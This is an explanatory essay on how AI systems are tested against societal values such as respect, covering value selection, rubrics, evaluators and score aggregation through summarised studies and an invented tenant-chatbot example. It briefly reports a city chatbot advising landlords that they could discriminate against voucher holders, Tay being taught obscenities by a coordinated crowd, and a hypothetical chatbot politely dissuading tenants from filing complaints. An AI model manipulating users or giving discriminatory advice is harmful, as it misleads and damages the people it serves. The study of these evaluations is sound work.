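# Choosing the values, the evaluators and the affected groups when AI systems are tested against societal values

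## What it means to test an AI system against societal values

A societal-values evaluation tests whether an AI system's behaviour accords with values held in a society, such as respect, fairness or privacy. Developers run these tests on their own products, and academics and governments run them too. In November 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, began one with 54 experts in fields such as culture and languages from nine Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). They looked for cultural stereotypes in the output of four language models, in English and in regional languages, as IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports.

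In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) found no official standard for which social impacts to evaluate or how to evaluate them. They also doubt that a neutral standard is possible, because a reply that suits one culture may be unsafe in another, and anyone who quantifies social impacts does so from a particular point of view.

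These tests examine only what an AI system produces. They can flag a potential harm, but finding out whether and how the outputs contribute to discrimination in, say, hiring or housing requires research on people and society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) separates the two levels for this reason.

### Tests with and without an answer key

To test a system's arithmetic, someone can ask it to multiply 17 by 23 and check whether it answers 391. Everyone who knows the correct answer will give the same mark, so it does not matter who does the marking.

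*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how much AI graders can depend on having an official answer. Six AI graders marked answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national examinations, first with the full marking guide, then with only the official answer, and then with neither. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well cut the graders' reliability from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means that the score depends only on the answer being marked and 0 means that it depends on who marked it. Scores also rose slightly. The graders could still mark a mathematics question reliably because they could work out the solution themselves, but on questions that they could only check against the official answer, they lost about two thirds of their ability to distinguish between the answers being marked. No humans marked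 these papers, so the figures apply only to AI graders.

Respect is harder to test than a subject whose correct answers exist but are unavailable, because a question about respect may have no single correct answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer no, reading it as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch person may answer yes, reading it as a slur from the Second World War. Both readings are correct, and the instruction is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which to use. Other instructions are vague, meaning that everyone understands them the same way but they don't specify where rudeness begins. Tightening the instructions helps with both problems, up to a point. Guerdan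 and colleagues reject deleting every ambiguous item, because many people regard judgements of harm as subjective by nature, and a test without those items would leave out much of what it was meant to measure.

New York City had a chatbot that advised businesses on city rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts how reporters found it suggesting that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The city took the chatbot down in February 2026. A lawyer can check its advice about vouchers against the law. But if the advice had been correct and the tone had humiliated voucher holders, someone would have had to ask people how the replies struck them, because there would have been no answer to look up.

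It matters whose judgements an AI system is tested against. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to score social media comments from 1 to 10. One comment read "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see". Disabled participants gave it 8.40 for toxicity, while Gemini, a Google language model of that year, gave it 2.60. The insult lies in the assumption behind the compliment, not in any rude word. Non-disabled participants also gave lower scores than disabled participants. Across the comments that the researchers had classed as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, the average ableism score was 7.15 from disabled participants and 6.19 from the others. Newer models may well come closer to the disabled participants' scores, but a developer could only find that out by collecting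 such scores for comparison, so human judgement remains the standard even when a machine does the scoring.

### The steps, in one invented example

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent, repairs and eviction, and wants to know whether it treats tenants, including disabled tenants, with respect. One tenant writes that she uses a wheelchair and that the lift in her building has been broken for two weeks. The chatbot correctly explains how to file a repair complaint, then adds that her determination is an inspiration. A housing lawyer can check the advice about the complaint, but the test also has to assess whether the remark about her determination is respectful.

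The officials first choose which values to test. They choose respect, though they could have chosen privacy or equal treatment of different kinds of tenant. Nobody will measure the values they leave out, which is why *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) treats the selection itself as a normative judgement about which harms are important.

The next step is the rubric, a set of written criteria, often with a scale and examples, that people use to score an output. The city's rubric might run from 1, for a reply that talks down to the tenant or treats a disability as a tragedy or a marvel, to 5, for a reply that addresses the tenant as a competent adult with a problem to solve. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) followed much the same steps in a real study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, in which disabled people marked ableist language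 in short stories by the language model GPT-4o. Before the marking began, the researchers showed participants a definition of ableism from Access Living, a disability organisation in Chicago, and asked whether they agreed with it. All of them agreed at least somewhat. Participants then took a tutorial that gave examples of strong and weak answers and included three attention checks, of which they had to pass two.

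The officials then need evaluators, the people who judge the outputs (many studies call them raters or annotators). They could use their own staff, hire strangers online, or ask the tenants. Tenants are an affected group, meaning people whose lives the system may change whether or not they use it. Disabled tenants are also a marginalised group, meaning an affected group with little power over how others treat or portray it, for example because of disability, ethnicity, caste or class. Smith and colleagues recruited 110 people through an online survey platform and matched each to a story about their own kind of disability, with 15 to 18 people per story. They also required a university degree and some experience of diversity or disability training. These requirements probably made the explanations more articulate, but they excluded every disabled person without a degree.

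Collecting the scores is the simplest part. Each evaluator reads a tenant's question and the chatbot's reply, picks a number and perhaps gives a reason. In the story study, participants rated how far they agreed that each sentence had ableist content. Unless they disagreed, they copied out the offending words, explained the problem and rewrote the sentence. The design of the form still matters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a form that allows only one choice hides the fact that an evaluator found two choices reasonable.

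After scoring, the officials check how much the evaluators agree, usually with a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Smith and colleagues got values between 0.175 and 0.396 on one common version, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In an arithmetic test, agreement this low would mean the marking had gone badly wrong. Smith and colleagues attribute it to the diversity of views among disabled people, which is plausible, but the figures alone cannot rule out carelessness or a poorly worded question.

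The officials must still combine many scores into one result, and the rule they use can decide the outcome. One story describes Emily, a blind character, making coffee and feeling "a sense of accomplishment". In a follow-up survey, 33% of participants called that line ableist because it treats an everyday task as a feat. The line would pass a majority vote. But Smith and colleagues summarized the human annotations by including any phrase that at least two people independently flagged for a similar reason, and the line would fail under a rule like that.

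Last, the officials report the results. "The chatbot scored 4.2 out of 5 for respect" omits the rubric, who the evaluators were, how much they disagreed and how their scores were combined. Smith and colleagues published all their annotations and tagged the ones their summary left out, so readers who dislike their rule for combining scores can apply another.

### Three decisions nobody can avoid

Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that there is no such thing as society's view. If he is right, even a very good test could not find it, and these choices are more than technicalities. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) is about designing AI systems and considers proposals to build a system that acts on the combined ethical views of society. In one, coherent extrapolated volition, a very powerful AI would work out what people would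 want if they were as intelligent as it is. In another, bottom-up ethics, the system picks up its morals from those around it, much as a child does.

Using society's values appeals partly because it seems fair, since programmers have no special right to impose their ethics on everyone else. Baum suspects it also appeals because it is convenient, since programmers who hand the question to society need not think about ethics themselves. Baum replies that individual views can add up to many different totals, depending on three decisions, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation. The designers cannot leave these decisions to the process, because it cannot start until someone has made them. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

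Baum writes that these issues "arise in all implementations of social choices, not just those involving AI". A societal-values evaluation is one such implementation, because it uses the judgements of individuals to produce a judgement in the name of some larger public. The people who run it therefore face the same three decisions as the people who build the system.

Standing is a person's claim to have their views counted. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from passengers who like to go fast, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. In the housing test, if only city staff score the replies, tenants have no standing. If the officials invite everyone who has used the chatbot, they will still miss the blind tenant who is as affected as anyone but gave up because the chatbot did not work with her screen reader.

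The testers find out what those people think by measuring it, and the results can depend on the method. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present, in which the yearly discount rates ran from minus 6% to infinity. Differences in method apparently explain much of that spread. Measurements of respect are unlikely to be more consistent. In the second part of their study, Smith and colleagues showed disabled participants two sets of comments on a story, one compiled from other disabled people's annotations and one from GPT-4o. When asked about individual sentences, participants agreed with both sets about equally, at 72.3% on average. When asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's, 23.4% chose the humans', and the rest had no preference. Style and layout probably account for much of that gap, but a tester who asked only the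 first question would still have reached a different conclusion from one who asked only the second. The city has the same problem if tenants give a reply 4 out of 5 on the form and then stop using the service.

Aggregation is the rule that combines many judgements into one result. Suppose twenty evaluators score the reply about the broken lift, and four of them are disabled. The other sixteen see a kind remark and give it 5; the four give it 1. The average is 4.2, a good mark. If the officials average each group separately and give the two groups equal weight, the result is 3. Both figures are correct, but they use different rules. Baum's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it. A small, persistent crowd taught it obscenities, because each message in effect counted as a vote. A city that judged its chatbot by counting clicks on a thumbs-down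 button would be using the same rule and inviting abuse. A landlords' association, for example, could ask its members to click. Baum returned to this danger in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024).

On Baum's account, the officials would still be making a decision about standing if they replaced the crowd with one experienced housing officer, because only the officer would then have standing. That decision may be defensible, but they would need to justify it.

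Testing leaves more room for disagreement than design in one respect. Designers need a single view for the system to act on, but the city can print the 5 and the 1 side by side in its report. To decide whether the chatbot goes live, however, officials need a pass mark. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* holds that such thresholds are legitimate only if they come from adequate institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or deliberation that centres the groups the system may affect. Berman and Cooper (2024), in *On the limits of evaluation*, go further and argue that many of the problems people bring to societal-impact evaluations are really problems of governance. Whether the city should answer disabled tenants with a chatbot at all, when it could pay a housing adviser, seems to be one of these problems, and it would remain open even if the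 evaluators scored every reply a 5.

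## Choosing which values to test

The officials in the housing example chose to test for respect, and a tenant could fairly ask them why. They could have drawn their list of values from a published catalogue of harms, statements of ethical principle, human rights, surveys of what people care about, or proposals from members of the public. These sources differ enough that a chatbot can do well on one list and badly on another.

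### Harms, principles and rights

A harm taxonomy sorts the ways AI systems can hurt people. The one that Solaiman and colleagues published in 2023 has seven dimensions that a tester can assess before anyone puts a model to a particular use. Bias, stereotypes and representational harms include demeaning or distorted portrayals of a group. Sensitive content includes hate speech and images that offend in a particular culture. Disparate performance means the model works worse for some people than others, such as speakers of a language with little training data. Privacy covers whether the model leaks personal information. The remaining dimensions are environmental impact, financial costs, and the pay and working conditions of the people who label data and filter out disturbing material.

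On this list, the chatbot's remark about the tenant's determination counts as a representational harm. Giving vaguer answers in Spanish than in English would count as disparate performance. Because the list covers harms and has no separate heading for respect, a curt, cold reply that hurts nobody in a recognised way would probably pass. The list also includes things that evaluators cannot find by reading replies, such as a data centre's emissions or a moderator's wages. For those, testers depend on what the developer discloses.

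*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a Google DeepMind study by Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), uses a different list of six areas. These include misinformation and harm to human autonomy, for example when a system wins a person's trust and then nudges them into something unsafe. Neither is among the seven dimensions above. If the housing chatbot gently talked tenants out of complaining, a tester could record it under the DeepMind list but might have no place for it under the other. Rauh and colleagues made their list by merging earlier catalogues, which is a sensible way to avoid gaps but can only collect harms that somebody has already written about. They then reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between 2018 and the end of 2023 and found very few for several of their areas, so listing a harm did not guarantee that a test for it existed.

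Governments, companies and civil society groups have also published many statements of the principles that AI should follow. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, arranged the values from these statements in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as privacy and security, share a motive, while values on opposite sides, such as privacy and explainability, are in tension. For example, the housing chatbot might reveal other tenants' private information by describing their cases to explain its estimate of a repair time. A plain list does not show such conflicts. Yurrita and colleagues want people other than engineers to help settle them. They also criticise audits for concentrating on bias and skipping values that are hard to quantify, such as contestability, which is people's ability to challenge a system's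 decisions. Even with a good list of principles, the tester still has to do the systematisation, which means turning a broad idea into a definition that evaluators can apply.

Evaluators can test against human rights, which many governments have already accepted and which draw attention to what happens to a person after a chatbot replies. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) draws on a Berkeley study in which Popken and Raman interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, journalism and education. In Singapore, small claims tribunals, where people appear without lawyers, use a chatbot to give litigants legal information. This saves them legal fees, but a wrong answer could damage their access to justice. An AI tutor in the United Arab Emirates supports disabled pupils' right to education by translating lessons between English and Arabic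 and turning them into audio. In Mexico, where some teachers have received no guidance on using language models, pupils may come to rely on a model instead of thinking for themselves, which Popken and Raman connect to freedom of thought.

Someone using a harm taxonomy might classify the wrong answer in Singapore as poor performance. Someone working from human rights would also ask how serious the consequences are for the litigant, and would have the same reason to test whether the housing chatbot gets eviction deadlines right. Human rights are less useful for judging tone, because the instruments protect dignity in general terms and hardly settle whether it is condescending to call a wheelchair user inspiring.

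The Berkeley interviews also show how much the list of values depends on where the models are used. Practitioners in the Global South tended to use them for more ambitious work than their counterparts in richer countries, often because there were too few lawyers or teachers, so both the benefits and the risks were greater. Popken and Raman also spoke to companies that build language models, which tested their models against their own responsible-AI policies. Only some of the companies had explicitly aligned these policies with human rights, and none said that it had evaluated harms in many countries at once. The 56 interviewees were mostly people who use the models at work or study them, so litigants or pupils might have named different rights.

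### What surveys can and cannot supply

Testers can use surveys of what large numbers of people say they value, rather than relying on experts. In the World Values Survey, people in many countries answer the same questions about religion, family, freedom and morality. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) used this survey to build a test called the World Values Benchmark.

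Johnson turns each survey question into several prompts with roughly the same meaning and calculates how likely the model is to give each of the survey's answers. She averages the results over the prompts and corrects for any general tendency to favour particular answer words. This gives a spread of answers, such as 60% for "very important" and 10% for "not at all important", which she compares with the spread among people in each country using KL divergence. This number is zero when two spreads are identical and grows as they differ more.

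Several prompts are necessary because wording strongly affects a model's answers. When Johnson asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, about religion, its answers depended on whether the prompt said "important" or "unimportant". PaLM's answers about whether it would object to having homosexuals as neighbours were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands. Current models may well give different results, so these findings are better evidence about the method than about AI today.

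Johnson wants evaluation to describe a model's values, not prescribe them. Her benchmark can show that a model answers like the average Russian respondent, but it has no pass mark and does not determine whether a model should answer like Russians, the Dutch or neither. This restraint is useful because survey results can easily become a target without anyone defending that choice. It also means that officials need another source for their chatbot's pass mark.

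The survey has limits as a source of values, too. It asks people about their own lives and opinions, and someone who considers religion very important may still not want a housing chatbot to mention God. Its questions cover hell and abortion but not, for instance, whether an official's compliment is patronising. And a country's spread of answers consists mostly of majority views, with small groups barely visible in it. (Differences between cultures also affect how people score outputs, which is a matter for the section on evaluators' backgrounds.)

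### Asking the public about AI directly

Two AI companies have asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave. They did this to shape their models, but a tester could use the same procedures to choose which values to test.

The earlier exercise took place in 2023. Anthropic trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles written by its own employees, against which a model compares possible replies. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation in San Francisco, recruited American adults to write another. The academic paper of the same name (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports a sample of 1,002 people that was representative by age, gender, income and region. The recruitment company's tools did not allow the researchers to include race.

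Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted confused and irrelevant statements. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But discussing a technology takes more interest than hearing of it, and many people affected by AI had neither discussed generative AI nor heard of it.

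Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about what the AI should do. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The organisers supplied 21 examples to start with, including one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements.

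To choose among these, the researchers first used an algorithm to sort participants by their voting patterns, and it found two opinion groups. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. A statement that 85% of each group supports scores about 0.72, while one with 99% support in one group and 70% in the other scores 0.69. Multiplying the shares protects the smaller group, because a statement that group firmly rejects gets a low score however popular it is with the larger one. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They wanted the numbers to match so that the training would work and the two constitutions would be comparable.

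This rule removes the values that people disagree about. It excluded one statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. That may be reasonable for a constitution that has to work for everyone, but a test built on such a list would leave out many of the questions on which people most need to know how a system behaves. The two groups were also based on voting patterns, so the rule did not protect disabled people or any other minority whose members were spread across both.

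Even so, the public constitution included a principle favouring replies that are "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities", which nothing in Anthropic's constitution closely matched. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, and the public one put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well in mathematics and language, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. On a standard test of stereotyping, the model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, and the difference was especially large for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic thinks the emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. This is plausible but unproven, because the team had no direct measure of how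 faithfully a model follows its constitution.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people about examples instead of principles. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. For every prompt, they ranked four possible replies, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added some of their own.

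To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had one of those models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may have agreed with people partly because it had already learned from data about human preferences.

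Researchers and an AI model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. For example, the automated method missed that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher noticed this when reading the explanations. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting others on grounds of principle or feasibility. The reviewers considered risks that participants had not had to think about, such as mass political manipulation. The company did not check with participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists such exercises among the company's ways of gathering feedback.

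The two methods have opposite weaknesses. People readily agree that an AI should be fair, but their agreement does not show what they would accept as fair in a given conversation. Rankings of real replies do show this, but only for the situations the company chose, and someone has to infer the value behind each ranking. For the housing chatbot, officials could combine the methods by asking tenants what they want from it, showing them a dozen replies, and checking whether their rankings fit their answers. Officials would still have to decide which tenants to ask, a question discussed later. In both companies' exercises, staff and their partners decided which of the public's views to keep.

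### Why "ethics" makes a poor entry on the list

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can test whether an AI system is ethical in general. A benchmark is a set of test items with a method for scoring the answers, and scoring requires a standard of correctness. A benchmark of ethics would therefore need moral facts, and its makers would need to know them. Some philosophers, called moral realists, believe that moral facts exist. Others hold that moral claims express attitudes, or that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side, but they object that developers of ethics benchmarks assume an answer to a question that philosophers have not settled.

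These benchmarks often use people's opinions in place of moral facts. The best-known case is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, for example a young person or an old one. A developer could score a car's software by how closely its choices match the average player's. But the average player's choice only shows what a certain set of people said they preferred, which doesn't establish how the car ought to act. Philosophers also designed such dilemmas to have no agreed answer, in order to expose tensions between moral theories. If a manufacturer then used the score to advertise its car as more ethical than a competitor's, buyers would not learn that the claim was based on agreement with the average player of an online game.

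One reply is that a test can work without any deep truth behind it, just as software can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns although unicorns don't exist. LaCroix and Luccioni answer that people agree on what a unicorn looks like and that the pictures are real, whereas data on moral opinion can only represent opinions or conventions. This seems right, but it narrows their conclusion. It is still possible to test whether a system follows a certain group's conventions, though their argument rules out calling the result "ethics".

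They also argue that, even if moral facts exist, no set of test items can include the world's endless unusual situations, and a system may fail badly in one that nobody tried. This is true, but it doesn't make a benchmark impossible. Driving tests and medical examinations have the same limitation, and people still learn something from them. A high score on a limited test justifies limited confidence, and the higher the stakes, the more cautious one should be.

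LaCroix and Luccioni propose to speak of values instead, because values always belong to someone, and so a tester has to say which values and whose. Changing the word is not enough, because a score for respect can leave out whose value it is, just as "the chatbot is ethical" does. Their proposal is useful because it requires testers to name the people, which the officials can do by putting "respect, as disabled tenants in this city judge it" on their list. Someone may object that this reduces morality to a poll, and that humiliating a tenant is wrong whatever the tenants think. The officials are free to believe that and make it a rule, but they should present it as their own standard.

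### What developers and outside evaluators actually test

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* has the fullest count of how many of these values people test. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. The researchers checked each one for the seven dimensions in Solaiman and colleagues' catalogue and scored the detail from 0 to 3. A source got 0 if it reported no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. When two people scored the same item independently, they gave the same score 85% of the time.

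| Dimension | Developers' release reports that cover it, out of 186 | Entries from outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 61 | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 93 | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 77 | 154 |
| Privacy | 32 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 | 0 |

Fifteen reports, or 8.06% of the total, mention labour. Outsiders contributed nothing on the subject, which is understandable because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms.

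Developers averaged 0.77 for detail and outsiders 2.64. Release reports alone average about 0.56, weighting the study's quarterly averages by number of models, and even academic developers, the best group, reached only 0.77. The developers' overall figure therefore apparently includes evaluations published after release, which tend to be more detailed. OpenAI, for instance, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt it at the start.

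Omissions also count differently in the two averages. A developer's release report gets a 0 for every dimension it omits, but an outside study of hate speech doesn't get a 0 for ignoring carbon emissions. Developers average about 1.7 on the dimensions their release reports cover. They still give less detail than outsiders do, but much of the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 comes from the dimensions they omit.

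Developers have also been reporting less over time. The average for release reports was 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022, 0.50 a year later and 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025. The researchers found the same trend within individual companies. Meta, for example, described its bias evaluations thoroughly for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest release in the study. Newer and smaller developers entering the count could also explain some of the decline. In the third quarter of 2025 the average recovered to 0.66, largely because of more reporting on bias, sensitive content and privacy. Environmental reporting fell further, and nobody reported on labour. That quarter's sample included only 11 models, so a few careful reports could account for the recovery.

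The researchers interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations to find out why. One, at a company, said that bias was not a priority "given the current political climate" and that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation. Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. A third said that sensitive content gets attention because it is easier to define and measure, and an academic added that companies see toxic output as a risk to their reputation. These explanations fit the numbers, but the group was small and mostly in the United States. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and showed them the trends before asking for reasons.

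These scores measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was. A developer could earn a 3 by describing in detail a test that treats gender as binary and consults no disabled people. A score of 0 doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, since companies may not publish their results. The study does establish that the public can learn far more about some values than others, and that convenience and reputation seem to influence this as much as the seriousness of the harm does. A tester who takes the list of values from other developers' reports will therefore adopt the same priorities.

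### When the system has the wrong goal

A more serious way to choose the wrong values is to accept the system's purpose and test only how well it behaves in pursuing it. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm competently predicted what each patient would cost, which Ragnedda and Ruiu consider the wrong thing to predict. Because less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with similar illnesses, Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. With a measure closer to medical need, their share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

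They argue that an audit that begins after an institution has fixed the goal can find nothing wrong with such a system. The auditors check the error rates and find the documents in order, and the public then receives a political decision about whom to help as if it were a technical finding. The same could happen to the city if it bought the chatbot to reduce the number of repair complaints. A chatbot that politely persuades tenants to wait another month would serve that goal, and everyone who read its replies might still give it a 5 for respect.

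Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want every important audit to include a "power test" to establish who defined the problem and what alternatives they considered, who controls the data and the model, who benefits and who suffers from the errors, and whether the people affected can challenge the outcome. Parts of this test already exist. The risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, includes a decision on whether an AI system is appropriate at all, and UNESCO's impact assessment covers whether its use is justified. The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to identify the groups a system will affect, but only encourages them to involve those groups "where appropriate".

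A tester usually can't change the goal, and one who works for the developer may not be welcome to question it. But the health algorithm is also evidence that a late test can expose a bad goal. Researchers examined it in 2019, when it was already in use, and found the problem by comparing its scores with how sick the patients were, not just with what they cost. Before the chatbot test begins, the housing officials can write down what the chatbot is for, who decided that, and what tenants would have without it. Then, like the researchers, they can add a measure that does not depend on the city's goal, such as how many tenants with a valid complaint file it and get the repair done. If that number falls while the scores for respect stay high, the problem is probably what the city asked the chatbot to do.

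## Turning a value into something evaluators can judge

The officials have "respect, as disabled tenants in this city judge it" on their list, but nobody can score a chatbot's reply against those words alone. One evaluator may look for politeness and another for condescension. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who test AI systems often jump from a broad idea straight to a task for evaluators. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping. The crowdworkers behind these tests had only a general definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as one.

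### Four levels between an idea and a score

Wallach and colleagues propose using a method that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out in 2001, which divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including the observable signs that count. The measurement instrument is whatever produces the scores, such as the instructions to evaluators and the rule for adding up their answers. The measurements are the scores.

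The main example is text that demeans social groups. A tester picks the groups and defines demeaning text by patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. People then count these patterns in each output, and the tester adds up the counts.

The housing officials could take respect through the same levels in at least two ways.

| Level | Respect as courtesy | Respect as equal treatment |
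|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything tenants and officials mean by "respect" | Everything tenants and officials mean by "respect" |
| Systematised concept | The chatbot is polite and takes an interest in the tenant | The chatbot treats a disabled tenant like any other adult with the same problem |
| Measurement instrument | One point each if the reply answers the question, contains no rude words, addresses the tenant personally and offers encouragement | One point each if the reply answers the question, contains no rude words, offers no praise for coping with a disability and says nothing that a non-disabled tenant would not hear |
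| Measurement for the reply about the broken lift | 4 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |

The reply loses two points under the second definition because it calls the tenant's determination an inspiration. Both definitions are reasonable and both scores are correct. Hiring more evaluators or training them better would not make the scores agree, because the evaluators are measuring different things.

Wallach and colleagues imagine almost the same case. Disabled people who read the definition of demeaning text might point out that it omits the pattern of calling them "inspirational", and they could do so without knowing anything about scoring software. The main reason Wallach and colleagues give for keeping the definition separate from the instrument is that policymakers, users and marginalised groups can then argue about what the test should measure, while specialists work out how to measure it.

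*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems as slippage between the levels, and says that a tester must also specify an amount, a set of instances and a population. The city, for example, could measure the share of replies to disabled tenants in March that were disrespectful. A test on questions that officials made up would not measure that share.

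Testers can detect some mismatches between a value and what their test measures by comparing the scores with other information. If scores for respect rise and fall with scores for friendliness, the test is probably measuring friendliness. If tenants who receive low-scoring replies complain no more than other tenants, the definition or the test may be faulty.

### A rubric for a guide cane

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) involved affected people in defining the value they wanted to measure. They asked people who knew certain objects what would make AI-generated images of those objects culturally appropriate. The participants were ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala.

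Researchers from these communities helped choose two objects for each one. The British objects were the guide cane, which blind people use to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The objects for Tamil Nadu were the pallanguzhi, a board game, and the mridangam, a drum used in classical music. The objects for Kerala were the kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the chundan vallam, a long racing boat.

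In online workshops of about an hour, a facilitator showed images one at a time and asked whether the public should see each one as a picture of the object, and why. Participants then listed what a good picture must show. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five. Each British session had one blind participant and a partner they chose, who was usually sighted, and the facilitator read out a description of every image. The descriptions followed a template designed by a blind researcher, and those of canes always covered shape, material and colour. The template made the images accessible but may also have steered participants towards those features.

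The researchers turned the comments into yes-or-no items, and an image had to meet all of them to count as appropriate. Five of the seven items for the guide cane concern whether a blind person could use it: "No deformed canes", "No curved (crooked) handles", a shape like a five-foot stick, a tip at the bottom, and "The body must have sections that are a white color". The other two rule out objects that sighted people mostly use or that merely look similar: "No wooden walking sticks", and no candy-cane stripes. Participants found it misleading and disappointing when a picture meant to show a guide cane showed a walking stick instead.

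For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the guide cane described a white cane "with a distinctive red band near the bottom" and a handle "designed for comfortable grip". In the workshops, the researchers learned that red tape often signals that the user is deafblind. An ordinary white cane would therefore fail GPT-4o's rubric, while a cane with a red band and the curved handle of a walking stick could pass. GPT-4o's rubrics also required the braille notetaker to have a screen, which is no use to a blind person, and left out the black disc on the drumheads that gives the mridangam its tone. Its rubric for the saree was close to the participants' version. Newer models may describe these objects more accurately, but that would not show how the people concerned want others to see the objects.

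### When someone else applies the rubric

Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new images of each object. The researcher who had led the workshops on an object scored its images, and GPT-4o scored them with the same rubric. A second researcher, who had not met the participants, also scored them. The table shows how often GPT-4o and the second researcher each agreed with the workshop leader on whether an image passed. The last column shows how often a judge who failed every image would have agreed with the workshop leader.

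| Object | Images that passed, according to the workshop leader | Agreement of GPT-4o | Agreement of second researcher | Agreement from failing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 64% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 92% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 94% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 94% | 88% |
| Chundan vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

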